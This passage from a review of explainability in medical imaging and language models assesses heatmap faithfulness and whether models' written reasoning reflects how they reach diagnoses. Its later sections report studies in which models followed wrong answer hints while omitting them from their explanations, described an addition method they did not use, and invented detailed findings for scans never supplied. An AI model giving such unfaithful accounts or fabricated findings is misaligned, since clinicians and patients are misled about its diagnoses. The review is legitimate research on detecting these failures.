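where f₋ₜ is the same model trained without t. Retraining a large network once for every image would take far too long, so the methods estimate the difference.

The two approaches can select different cases, because a near-duplicate of the patient's X-ray may have had little influence on a model that learned the same thing from thousands of other X-rays. With either approach, the viewer has to work out what the cases have in common. A pathologist who sees five similar slides of the same cancer may assume they were matched by tissue, although they also come from the same medical centre.

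### Location, importance and inference

A heatmap marks a location, but many things can occupy the same location. Colour low in the left lung could reflect pneumonia, an old scar or a tube crossing the area. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using a photograph of a cat as an example. Grad-CAM marks the cat but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind. They combined Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map, which brought out the stripes, but a viewer still has to decide whether the stripes or something else in the same pixels mattered.

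Feature scores and concepts show what influenced a model's diagnosis, but not how it led the model to that diagnosis. In the Shapley example, fever scored 0.20. The model may have learned that infection causes fever, or that patients with fever tend to come from a ward where the labelling software counted even a possible pneumonia as positive. If the model's outputs are the same in both cases, fever gets the same score.

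Similarly, the methods can show that a missing cough lowered the output, but not that it did so because pneumonia normally causes a cough. Abductive explanations come closest, since they give a rule that the model follows, but they give no grounds for the rule, so the user has to supply the missing inference.

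## Do heatmaps and other post-hoc explanations show what the model used?

Researchers test heatmaps in two ways that are easy to confuse. They test localisation by comparing the map with an expert's outline of the disease. They can test faithfulness by changing the model or the image and checking whether the map changes accordingly.

A localisation test compares a heatmap with an outline of the disease, so it tests the model and the explanation method together, and a poor match does not show which of them failed. If a classifier responds to the metal letter a hospital places on its X-rays, a faithful heatmap will fail the test because it marks the letter and misses the pneumonia entirely, even though it exposes the shortcut. An unfaithful map can still pass, because a patch of colour over the lower lungs will often overlap with pneumonia by chance.

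### Heatmaps compared with experts' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia on chest X-rays. They scored each map by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outlined abnormality, and recall is the share of the outlined abnormality that the map marks.

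| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline does not depend on the patient or the model, but it located pneumonia better than every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. SmoothGrad heatmaps located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

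Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained for that task. Their results support this recommendation, but the low scores do not prove that the maps were unfaithful, because the networks may have used something outside the outlines.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten chest findings. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Its coarse grid would produce that pattern even if the model had used exactly the right pixels. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily tell whether the errors came from the model or the saliency method.

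Developers still ask clinicians whether heatmaps look right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier published in 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps. They judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They also noticed colour on visible artefacts in 9%. The review measured plausibility, and it covered only images that the model had classified correctly, where a misleading map would have done the least harm.

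### Maps that survive the loss of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on the model at all, a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. They replaced the weights of networks trained on ordinary images with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

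A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but could only guess on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how the image relates to the diagnosis.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps when the weights became random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues' finer version of Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp boundaries in any picture without a trained model. On an X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs, the heart and any metal letters, and a radiologist could easily mistake the result for evidence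 that the model used the anatomy.

The Integrated Gradients map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after several of the network's layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the picture appear in the map whatever the gradients are. Someone judging the map by eye would not have noticed that the network was broken.

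When Arun and colleagues ran the first test on X-rays, five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. XRAI was the best at locating both diseases but failed the test for both, so a hospital that chose its heatmap software by localisation alone would have picked a method whose maps barely depended on what the network had learned.

Guided Backprop passed for both diseases, though it had failed in the 2018 study. The two studies used different criteria. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the network changed the method's maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. This may be lenient for chest X-rays, since most chests look alike and so do their maps.

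Passing such a test is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the model used. A method that used the network's weights only to pick a random spot on the image would pass, because new weights would move the spot.

### Explanations that contradict one another

A clinician normally sees the output of one explanation method, and a different method might have marked something else. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. None of the data was medical, but medical researchers use the same methods.

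On photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.001 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SmoothGrad describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes near the image, while Integrated Gradients describes the whole change in output from a baseline to the image. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right either. LIME and Kernel SHAP both work by hiding patches of the image, so if hiding patches distorts the model's output, the error will affect both explanations.

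Users have little to guide them when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Retraining can also change the map. Arun and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same pneumothorax images, from different random starting points. The similarity between the two networks' maps, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. Some of the difference may accurately reflect the networks, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis through different cues. But a clinician who had learned to read one network's maps could find them quite different after a software update.

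### Tests with a planted shortcut

The true explanation of an ordinary model is unknown, but researchers can build a model for which they know a large part of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees. For the hands, the model's task was to estimate the stage of bone development, and the researchers added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of a child before puberty.

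The researchers then tested whether the model relied on the artefact by adding it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as reliant only if more than 85% of these images switched to "pre-puberty", and as "clean" only if fewer than 10% did.

The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. Each number is a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

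| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag's position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag's position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the model relied on the tag, the maps marked it in images that contained one, so a user who already suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But the maps also marked the tag, only somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

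The user has nothing to recognise in an untagged image. The low scores in the bottom row mean that three of the methods produced different maps for the reliant and clean models. But a hospital has only one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and Arun and colleagues found that maps differ between separately trained networks anyway.

None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also struggled with the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV did not reveal any of the artefacts.

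The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had received no warning about possible artefacts, the median rating for a model that relied on them was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made these participants more hesitant, but they did not reject the model. Among those who had received a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

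### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues disagree with part of this conclusion. In the paper that introduced Explainer Divergence Scores, they argue that explanations can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people don't notice it. They tested this by replacing the human reader with a classifier.

Researchers trained 200 networks to recognise simple shapes, 100 that relied on an artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to identify the kind of network from its explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.50.

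| Artefact | Heatmaps, flat shapes | Heatmaps, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even for images that had no artefact and came from a class unrelated to it. A person would have seen nothing unusual in those heatmaps. Influential training examples also did well, scoring between 0.68 and 0.89. An automatic method for extracting concepts scored lower, between 0.57 and 0.74.

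Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores in the 2022 study. They generated heatmaps of pure noise, and these scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a map marks a known artefact, where a perfect map scores 1. Such scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

The shortcut was less "unknown" than the term suggests, though, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks that relied on the same artefact. A hospital that could supply such examples would already know about the shortcut. The experiment shows that reliance on an artefact leaves traces in an explanation, but nobody detected an artefact without examples, and the images were far simpler than X-rays.

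### The right region and the wrong feature

Covering part of an image tests more directly whether a model needs that part. *Mask of Truth* did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. The researchers trained some networks on complete images and others on images with either the lungs or everything else hidden.

Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were using more than these three facts. Networks trained on complete images did better with only the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

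Some signs of disease could remain outside the mask, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the X-rays. The images with the lungs masked out contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The resident therefore could not recognise most of what the networks used.

The researchers also made SHAP maps, with mixed results. For an enlarged heart, SHAP marked both the heart and a pacemaker. A pacemaker is a plausible shortcut because patients with heart disease often have one, but it does not enlarge the heart. With the lung region hidden, SHAP marked places near the edge of the image that had no apparent medical meaning. The researchers could see where in the image the network was responding, but they could not identify the features that caused the response.

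Ophthalmologists look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A large cup, the hollow in the centre of the disc, suggests glaucoma if it is large relative to the disc. The networks scored 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 or less, close to guessing, with the disc hidden. SHAP also marked the disc, so both checks suggested that the networks used the right evidence.

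The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The AUC of the network trained on isolated discs rose to 1.0. The network had responded to the size of the visible area, which is not a sign of glaucoma. This experiment altered the mask, not the patient's anatomy, so it does not prove that a network trained on complete photographs makes the same mistake. But a heatmap would look the same whether the network compared the cup with the disc or measured only the disc, and an ophthalmologist would probably approve of it either way.

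### Comparing maps across a dataset

Combining thousands of heatmaps may reveal a pattern even if each one is noisy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that looks for a suspected shortcut across a whole test set. One example tests whether a network that detects fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex.

The method compares three networks. The first is the one under suspicion. The second learns the same diagnosis from data in which sex does not predict disease, and the third learns to identify the patient's sex. The software then works as follows:

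1. Make a heatmap for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into the same small regions and rank the regions by their average score.
3. Take the median rank of each region across all the images, which gives one ranking for each network.
4. Remove from the suspect network's ranking, and from the sex network's ranking, whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict.
5. Correlate what is left of the two rankings.

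The result is a partial correlation. A high value means that the suspect network and the sex network concentrate on the same regions more than the diagnosis itself would explain.

Achara and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training X-rays in which almost all patients with fluid were women and almost all patients without it were men. For one network design, the partial correlation was about 0.9. As the researchers added more men with fluid and women without it, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should if the method measures reliance on sex.

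A classifier that predicted the patient's sex from the network's internal activity performed almost equally well on the most biased network (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (AUC 0.91). OSCAR came closer to distinguishing a network that uses a cue from one that only encodes it.

When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, the method traced the shortcut to gendered features such as the lower face. When the researchers reduced the influence of those regions, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 21% to 75% in one network. On the X-rays, the same correction raised it only from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another. The X-ray maps showed influence spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may explain this, in which case there is no small region to suppress.

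OSCAR does not need anyone to mark where the shortcut is, but someone must suspect that the model uses sex as a shortcut, and every patient's sex must be on record. Faults in the heatmaps, which came from Grad-CAM in the main experiments, also affect its results. Taking a median will largely cancel errors that vary at random from image to image, but it will not remove a heatmap method's bias towards the same region in every image.

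### Counterfactual images and dermatologists

The most convincing success comes from changing the image and then asking doctors to describe the change. DeGrave, who had led the study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detection, worked with Cai and colleagues to audit five classifiers this way. The classifiers separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The audit appears in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

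A generative network altered photographs of skin to produce pairs of similar images, one that a classifier rated as more likely to be melanoma and one that it rated as less likely. Dermatologists then compared the images and described the differences in medical terms. A difference that recurs across many pairs may be something the classifier uses.

The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and lighting, so it could mislead a classifier in a clinic with different equipment. Skin texture is harder to judge, because it might reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, or only the way someone took the photograph.

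With this approach, researchers do not have to guess the shortcut in advance, as they do with TCAV and OSCAR. A pair of images can show whether the lesion's colour, shape or texture changed, whereas a heatmap over the lesion cannot separate these features. Researchers can also test the explanation by running the altered image through the classifier and confirming that the output changes.

That link applies to the alteration as a whole, not to each part of it, so developers would still need to test colour balance separately by shifting it in unaltered photographs and rerunning the classifier. Dermatologists can also name only the differences they notice, so they would miss signals like the fine detail that let networks recognise race in X-rays.

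Better image generators have made the method easier to apply elsewhere. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a version for retinal photographs that uses diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. It can add the lesions of diabetic retinopathy to a healthy patient's photograph while leaving the blood vessels and optic disc recognisable, and experts found the results realistic. However, a generator that has learned what diabetic retinopathy looks like may add typical lesions that the classifier does not need, so a realistic image can overstate how closely the classifier's reasoning resembles an ophthalmologist's.

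### Reading a model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder analyses the model's internal activity, whereas the methods so far start from the image or the output. It is designed to break that activity down into separate concepts, because single neurons do not correspond to individual concepts.

The autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train after the main model is finished. Let a be the list of activity values in one layer of a chest X-ray model. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the original:

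f = ReLU(W·a + b)

â = D·f + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises every active feature, and λ sets how strongly. A layer with 1,000 neurons might become 16,000 features, of which only about 50 are active for any one X-ray. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to specialise.

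Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most. If the top 20 all show pacemakers, they might call it the pacemaker feature. Unlike TCAV, this method does not require anyone to think of pacemakers first, so it could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

The name is still only a hypothesis. The 20 images might all come from portable scanners, or the feature might also respond weakly to hundreds of images with no pacemaker. Researchers can test whether the feature picks out pacemakers in new images, including images that activate it only moderately. Asking radiologists whether the top images have something in common measures plausibility, for the same reason that asking them about heatmaps does.

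A model may not use a feature even if researchers have named it accurately. Basu and colleagues' language model, for example, encoded hazards that it did not flag. To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to suppress it and see whether the diagnosis changes, preferably by more than when they suppress other features of similar strength. Lindsey and colleagues did the first part of this test when they suppressed the preeclampsia features, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.

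For an image model, the feature can also be checked by digitally removing the pacemaker from an X-ray, which should weaken the feature and change the output in the same direction as suppressing the feature does. If the two results disagree, the feature probably represents something else. A negative result is harder to interpret because the autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activity exactly, and a shortcut could be in the part it leaves out.

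### One patient or many

Post-hoc explanations are more useful for auditing a model than for justifying its output for one patient. An invented example shows how much the number of cases matters. Suppose one in ten classifiers in a hospital's field relies on the metal letter, and a heatmap method marks the letter in 60% of images if the classifier relies on it and in 40% if it does not. Before anyone looks at a heatmap, the odds that a given classifier relies on the letter are 1 to 9.

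If a doctor sees one map with colour on the letter, the odds rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The probability goes from 10% to 14%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If an auditor examines 100 maps and 60 mark the letter, the factor is

1.5⁶⁰ · (0.4/0.6)⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

and the probability exceeds 99%. The same poor method is almost useless for one case and nearly conclusive for a hundred.

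The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the auditor knows both rates. If the method marks the letter because it marks every sharp edge, a hundred maps contain little more information than one. The auditor has to get the rates from experiments that plant shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did, in the same kind of image and model.

An auditor who sees a suspicious pattern in the maps can also test it with an experiment, such as swapping the letters or correcting the colour balance. The experiment can confirm or reject the suspicion without relying on the maps. A false lead wastes some time, but if the suspicion is confirmed, the developers can retrain the model before it affects any patients.

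A clinician with one patient usually has no such opportunity and has to accept or overrule the output. Knowing that the model generally uses the lungs is not enough for that decision, because it may have used the letter this time. Colour over the right area is not enough either, as the optic disc example shows. Software could help by removing a suspect feature from this patient's image and reporting how much the probability changes. If hiding the letter lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.30, the clinician has a reason to distrust the result. If it stays at 0.85, the clinician can rule out one shortcut but still needs other evidence that the patient has pneumonia.

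## Do a language model's written reasons report how it reached the diagnosis?

A language model can write its own explanation of a diagnosis, so a clinician does not need a separate method, such as a heatmap, to get one. In the preeclampsia case, the model wrote its reason after its answer, so that text cannot have influenced the answer. Many newer models first write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought, and the answer that follows could depend on it.

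### Why the text might carry the reasoning, and why it might not

A language model can build on steps it has already written, because each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a doctor asks how much syrup to give an 18 kg child at 15 mg per kg, when each millilitre contains 24 mg. If the model writes "18 × 15 = 270 mg", it can use the 270 to work out the volume, 270/24 = 11.25 ml. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both calculations in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how many steps fit. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence for this limit. It also describes components of language models that retrieve written results and carry them forward.

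But a model may not need written steps to reach a diagnosis. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out the steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and often made little difference on questions that depend on knowledge. If a model has learned to associate silver hair and repeated infections with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, it could reach that diagnosis before writing any steps, then write steps that lead to it.

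A model can also describe a method it did not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one.

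Researchers therefore test both whether the answer depends on the written steps and whether the steps mention what changed the answer. A chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other. Text that had no effect on the answer can still be accurate, as the preeclampsia rationale partly was.

### Hints and damaged reasoning

Two studies from 2023 introduced the tests that most later work uses. In one, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. On new questions, the models often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position and justified whatever option the models had chosen.

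Lanham and colleagues instead altered the chain of thought, by cutting it short, rewording it, deleting steps or replacing it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when dots replace its reasoning, it probably did not need the reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often, but still leave many out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added a hint to each question in the form of a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans used a different set of hints and found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures shows that the rate depends heavily on the hint.

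### Commercial models on medical exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to medicine. They gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the first experiment, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with words copied from the question. The researchers replaced one set of copied words with "REDACTED" and asked the question again, then repeated this for every step. Causal density is their term for the average share of steps whose redaction changed the answer. In another experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong.

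| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal density | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

A model that used every finding it cited could still have a low causal density. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and white blood cells that contain large microbe-filled cavities. The model cited all three findings for Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor who lost any one of them would probably still make the diagnosis from the other two, so removing them one at a time would not change the answer. The redaction was also incomplete. The researchers hid "recurrent bacterial infections" but not the mention, in the next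 sentence, of the boy's several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

The redaction experiment also altered the question rather than the model's written reasoning, so it can show that the model didn't need a finding to reach its answer, but not whether it relied on what it wrote about that finding.

Removing steps slightly lowered accuracy in all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also say that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign of rationalisation, but their figures do not support this. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Removing steps spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, so per hundred questions it spoiled about 4.6 answers and corrected about 2.5.

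The hint experiment is stronger evidence, because the hint clearly changed the answers. Claude followed 80 wrong hints and mentioned 41 of them. In the other 39 cases, and in every case where ChatGPT or Gemini followed a wrong hint, the model gave medical reasons for its wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. Claude followed about 80% of wrong hints whether or not it mentioned them. When the hint was correct, none of the three models mentioned it.

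The design probably increased the number of omissions recorded. The prompt limited the reasoning to two to four sentences, and the software searched for acknowledgements using set phrases, so it could have missed subtle ones. A model might also reasonably treat a statement about the correct answer as information from the user, which would excuse following the hint but not leaving it out of the explanation.

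The models had nearly lost a weakness seen in 2023, a bias towards whichever answer position was correct in the example questions. When Afolabi and colleagues made B the correct option in every example, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

They also had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than the other models', while the laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. The groups were small, but patients may be unable to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely readable.

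### Clinical concepts that the answer did not need

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, using 150 exam questions. Each model cited clinical concepts as reasons for its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. Only 23.3% of these removals changed the answer.

In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. The researchers also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that changed the answer. However, the model had inferred the syndrome itself, and the syndrome does not appear in the printed case summary, so it is unclear what they removed.

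Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right. On average, 21% of the concepts changed a right answer and 40% changed a wrong one. They suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and generate justifications for them afterwards.

Another explanation is that easy questions contain several clues, any of which is enough, while a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit. This fits the other results, which showed that concepts mattered more on hard questions and less when a model gave the same answer every time the researchers asked. A useful control would be to remove irrelevant text of the same length and count how often the answer changes.

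The models' reasons were also less stable than their answers. Across ten runs of the same question, a model's most common answer appeared in 73% to 96% of runs on average, depending on the model, but any two of its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Differences in wording may explain some of the low overlap, since "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" could count as different concepts. Still, a clinician who asked twice could get the same diagnosis with apparently different reasons.

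In 2025, Bedi and colleagues instead changed the answer options, replacing the correct one in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose this option when the diagnosis isn't listed, while one that has learned which answers tend to go with which questions will tend to choose a wrong one. Afolabi and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially in every model. This suggests that pattern matching accounted for part of the original accuracy. But the new format is also harder, because the model has to rule out every other option, so the size of the fall does not measure how much reasoning the models did.

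### When the question changes and the reasoning does not

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions and checked whether the written reasoning changed too. They tested 14 models on four collections of medical questions.

One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years in people who live at high altitude. The model chose acetazolamide again, and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness.

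The chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits with this outcome:

CDR = P(reasoning does not mention the new detail, and answer does not change)

The measure covers edits that change the patient's age or sex, reverse the severity of a condition, or turn a finding into its opposite, such as "reports fever" into "does not report fever". The researchers could calculate it for 11 open models but not for the three commercial ones, because they had not saved the commercial models' reasoning. The results below are averages for the 11 models, and two of the four figures follow from the others by subtraction.

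| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

A good model should usually keep its answer after these edits, so the 72.9% rate is not an error rate. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither judged that the edit had clearly changed the correct answer. Acetazolamide, for instance, is still a reasonable choice in the edited question because doctors have also used it for the chronic illness. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model read the edit.

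The chain-decoupling rate thus depends mainly on whether the reasoning mentions the new detail. Leaving it out can be harmless, since a doctor explaining how to treat a broken wrist may not mention the patient's sex. The mountain sickness reasoning is worse because it discusses a condition that the question no longer names, but the rate counts both cases the same way.

The method of detecting mentions made little difference. The main analysis searched for the new word, so it could have missed a paraphrase such as "a longer illness". When Xu and colleagues had another language model judge the meaning, the rate was 74.3%. Neither method can detect whether a model used the new detail without mentioning it.

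Two further tests measured accuracy instead of what the reasoning mentioned. In the first, the researchers damaged the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. In the second, nine open models answered without any written reasoning. The median model did about as well as it had with reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B did 12 points better.

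These results are good evidence that most of the models did not need the text to do well on such questions, but weaker evidence that the text had no effect when it was present. The models could still see the question while they continued from damaged reasoning, so they could have solved it from the beginning. Accuracy can also stay similar when individual answers change in opposite directions.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, and say that this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful. Decorative reasoning can still match how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might infer pneumonia internally from fever and a cough, then write that fever and a cough suggest pneumonia.

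Most of the open models are small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and one answered only 24% of the questions correctly. Training for longer reasoning did not reliably lower the rate, which was 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 but 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained on medical reasoning.

### Reports on scans that nobody supplied

Vision-language models take in images as well as text, and can describe an X-ray and reason about it in words. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture was visible on a chest X-ray, without supplying the images. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those often used in benchmark tests, the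 figure rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Many replies described a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall more replies named a disease, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed unnoticed, a patient's record could contain a detailed report of a disease that no image showed.

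Four leading models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed every leading vision-language model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The model had never processed an X-ray, so every visual detail in its reasoning was a rationalisation.

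The comparison with the leading models is not entirely fair, because the small model had trained on this benchmark and could learn its patterns, such as which options tend to be correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of a weakness in the other models. Asadi and colleagues also say they are not claiming that models never use images. A model that invents findings when the image is missing may still use the image when it is there.

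To find out whether a model's written reasons report how it reached the diagnosis, researchers have to change the image. *CheXthought* (2026), which introduces a collection of clinicians' reasoning about chest X-rays, describes such tests on 300 X-rays. The researchers removed the image, covered a region or blurred the whole picture, and examined how the models' reasoning changed. If a model still describes fluid in the lower left lung after that area is covered, the description did not come from that part of the image.

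Heatmaps are not a reliable substitute for written reasons in these models. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested existing attribution methods on cases where the researchers had established by intervention which visual evidence drove the prediction. Methods based on attention, gradients, prompting and perturbation often failed to find that evidence. The paper proposes instead altering recognisable anatomical regions and measuring the effect on the output.

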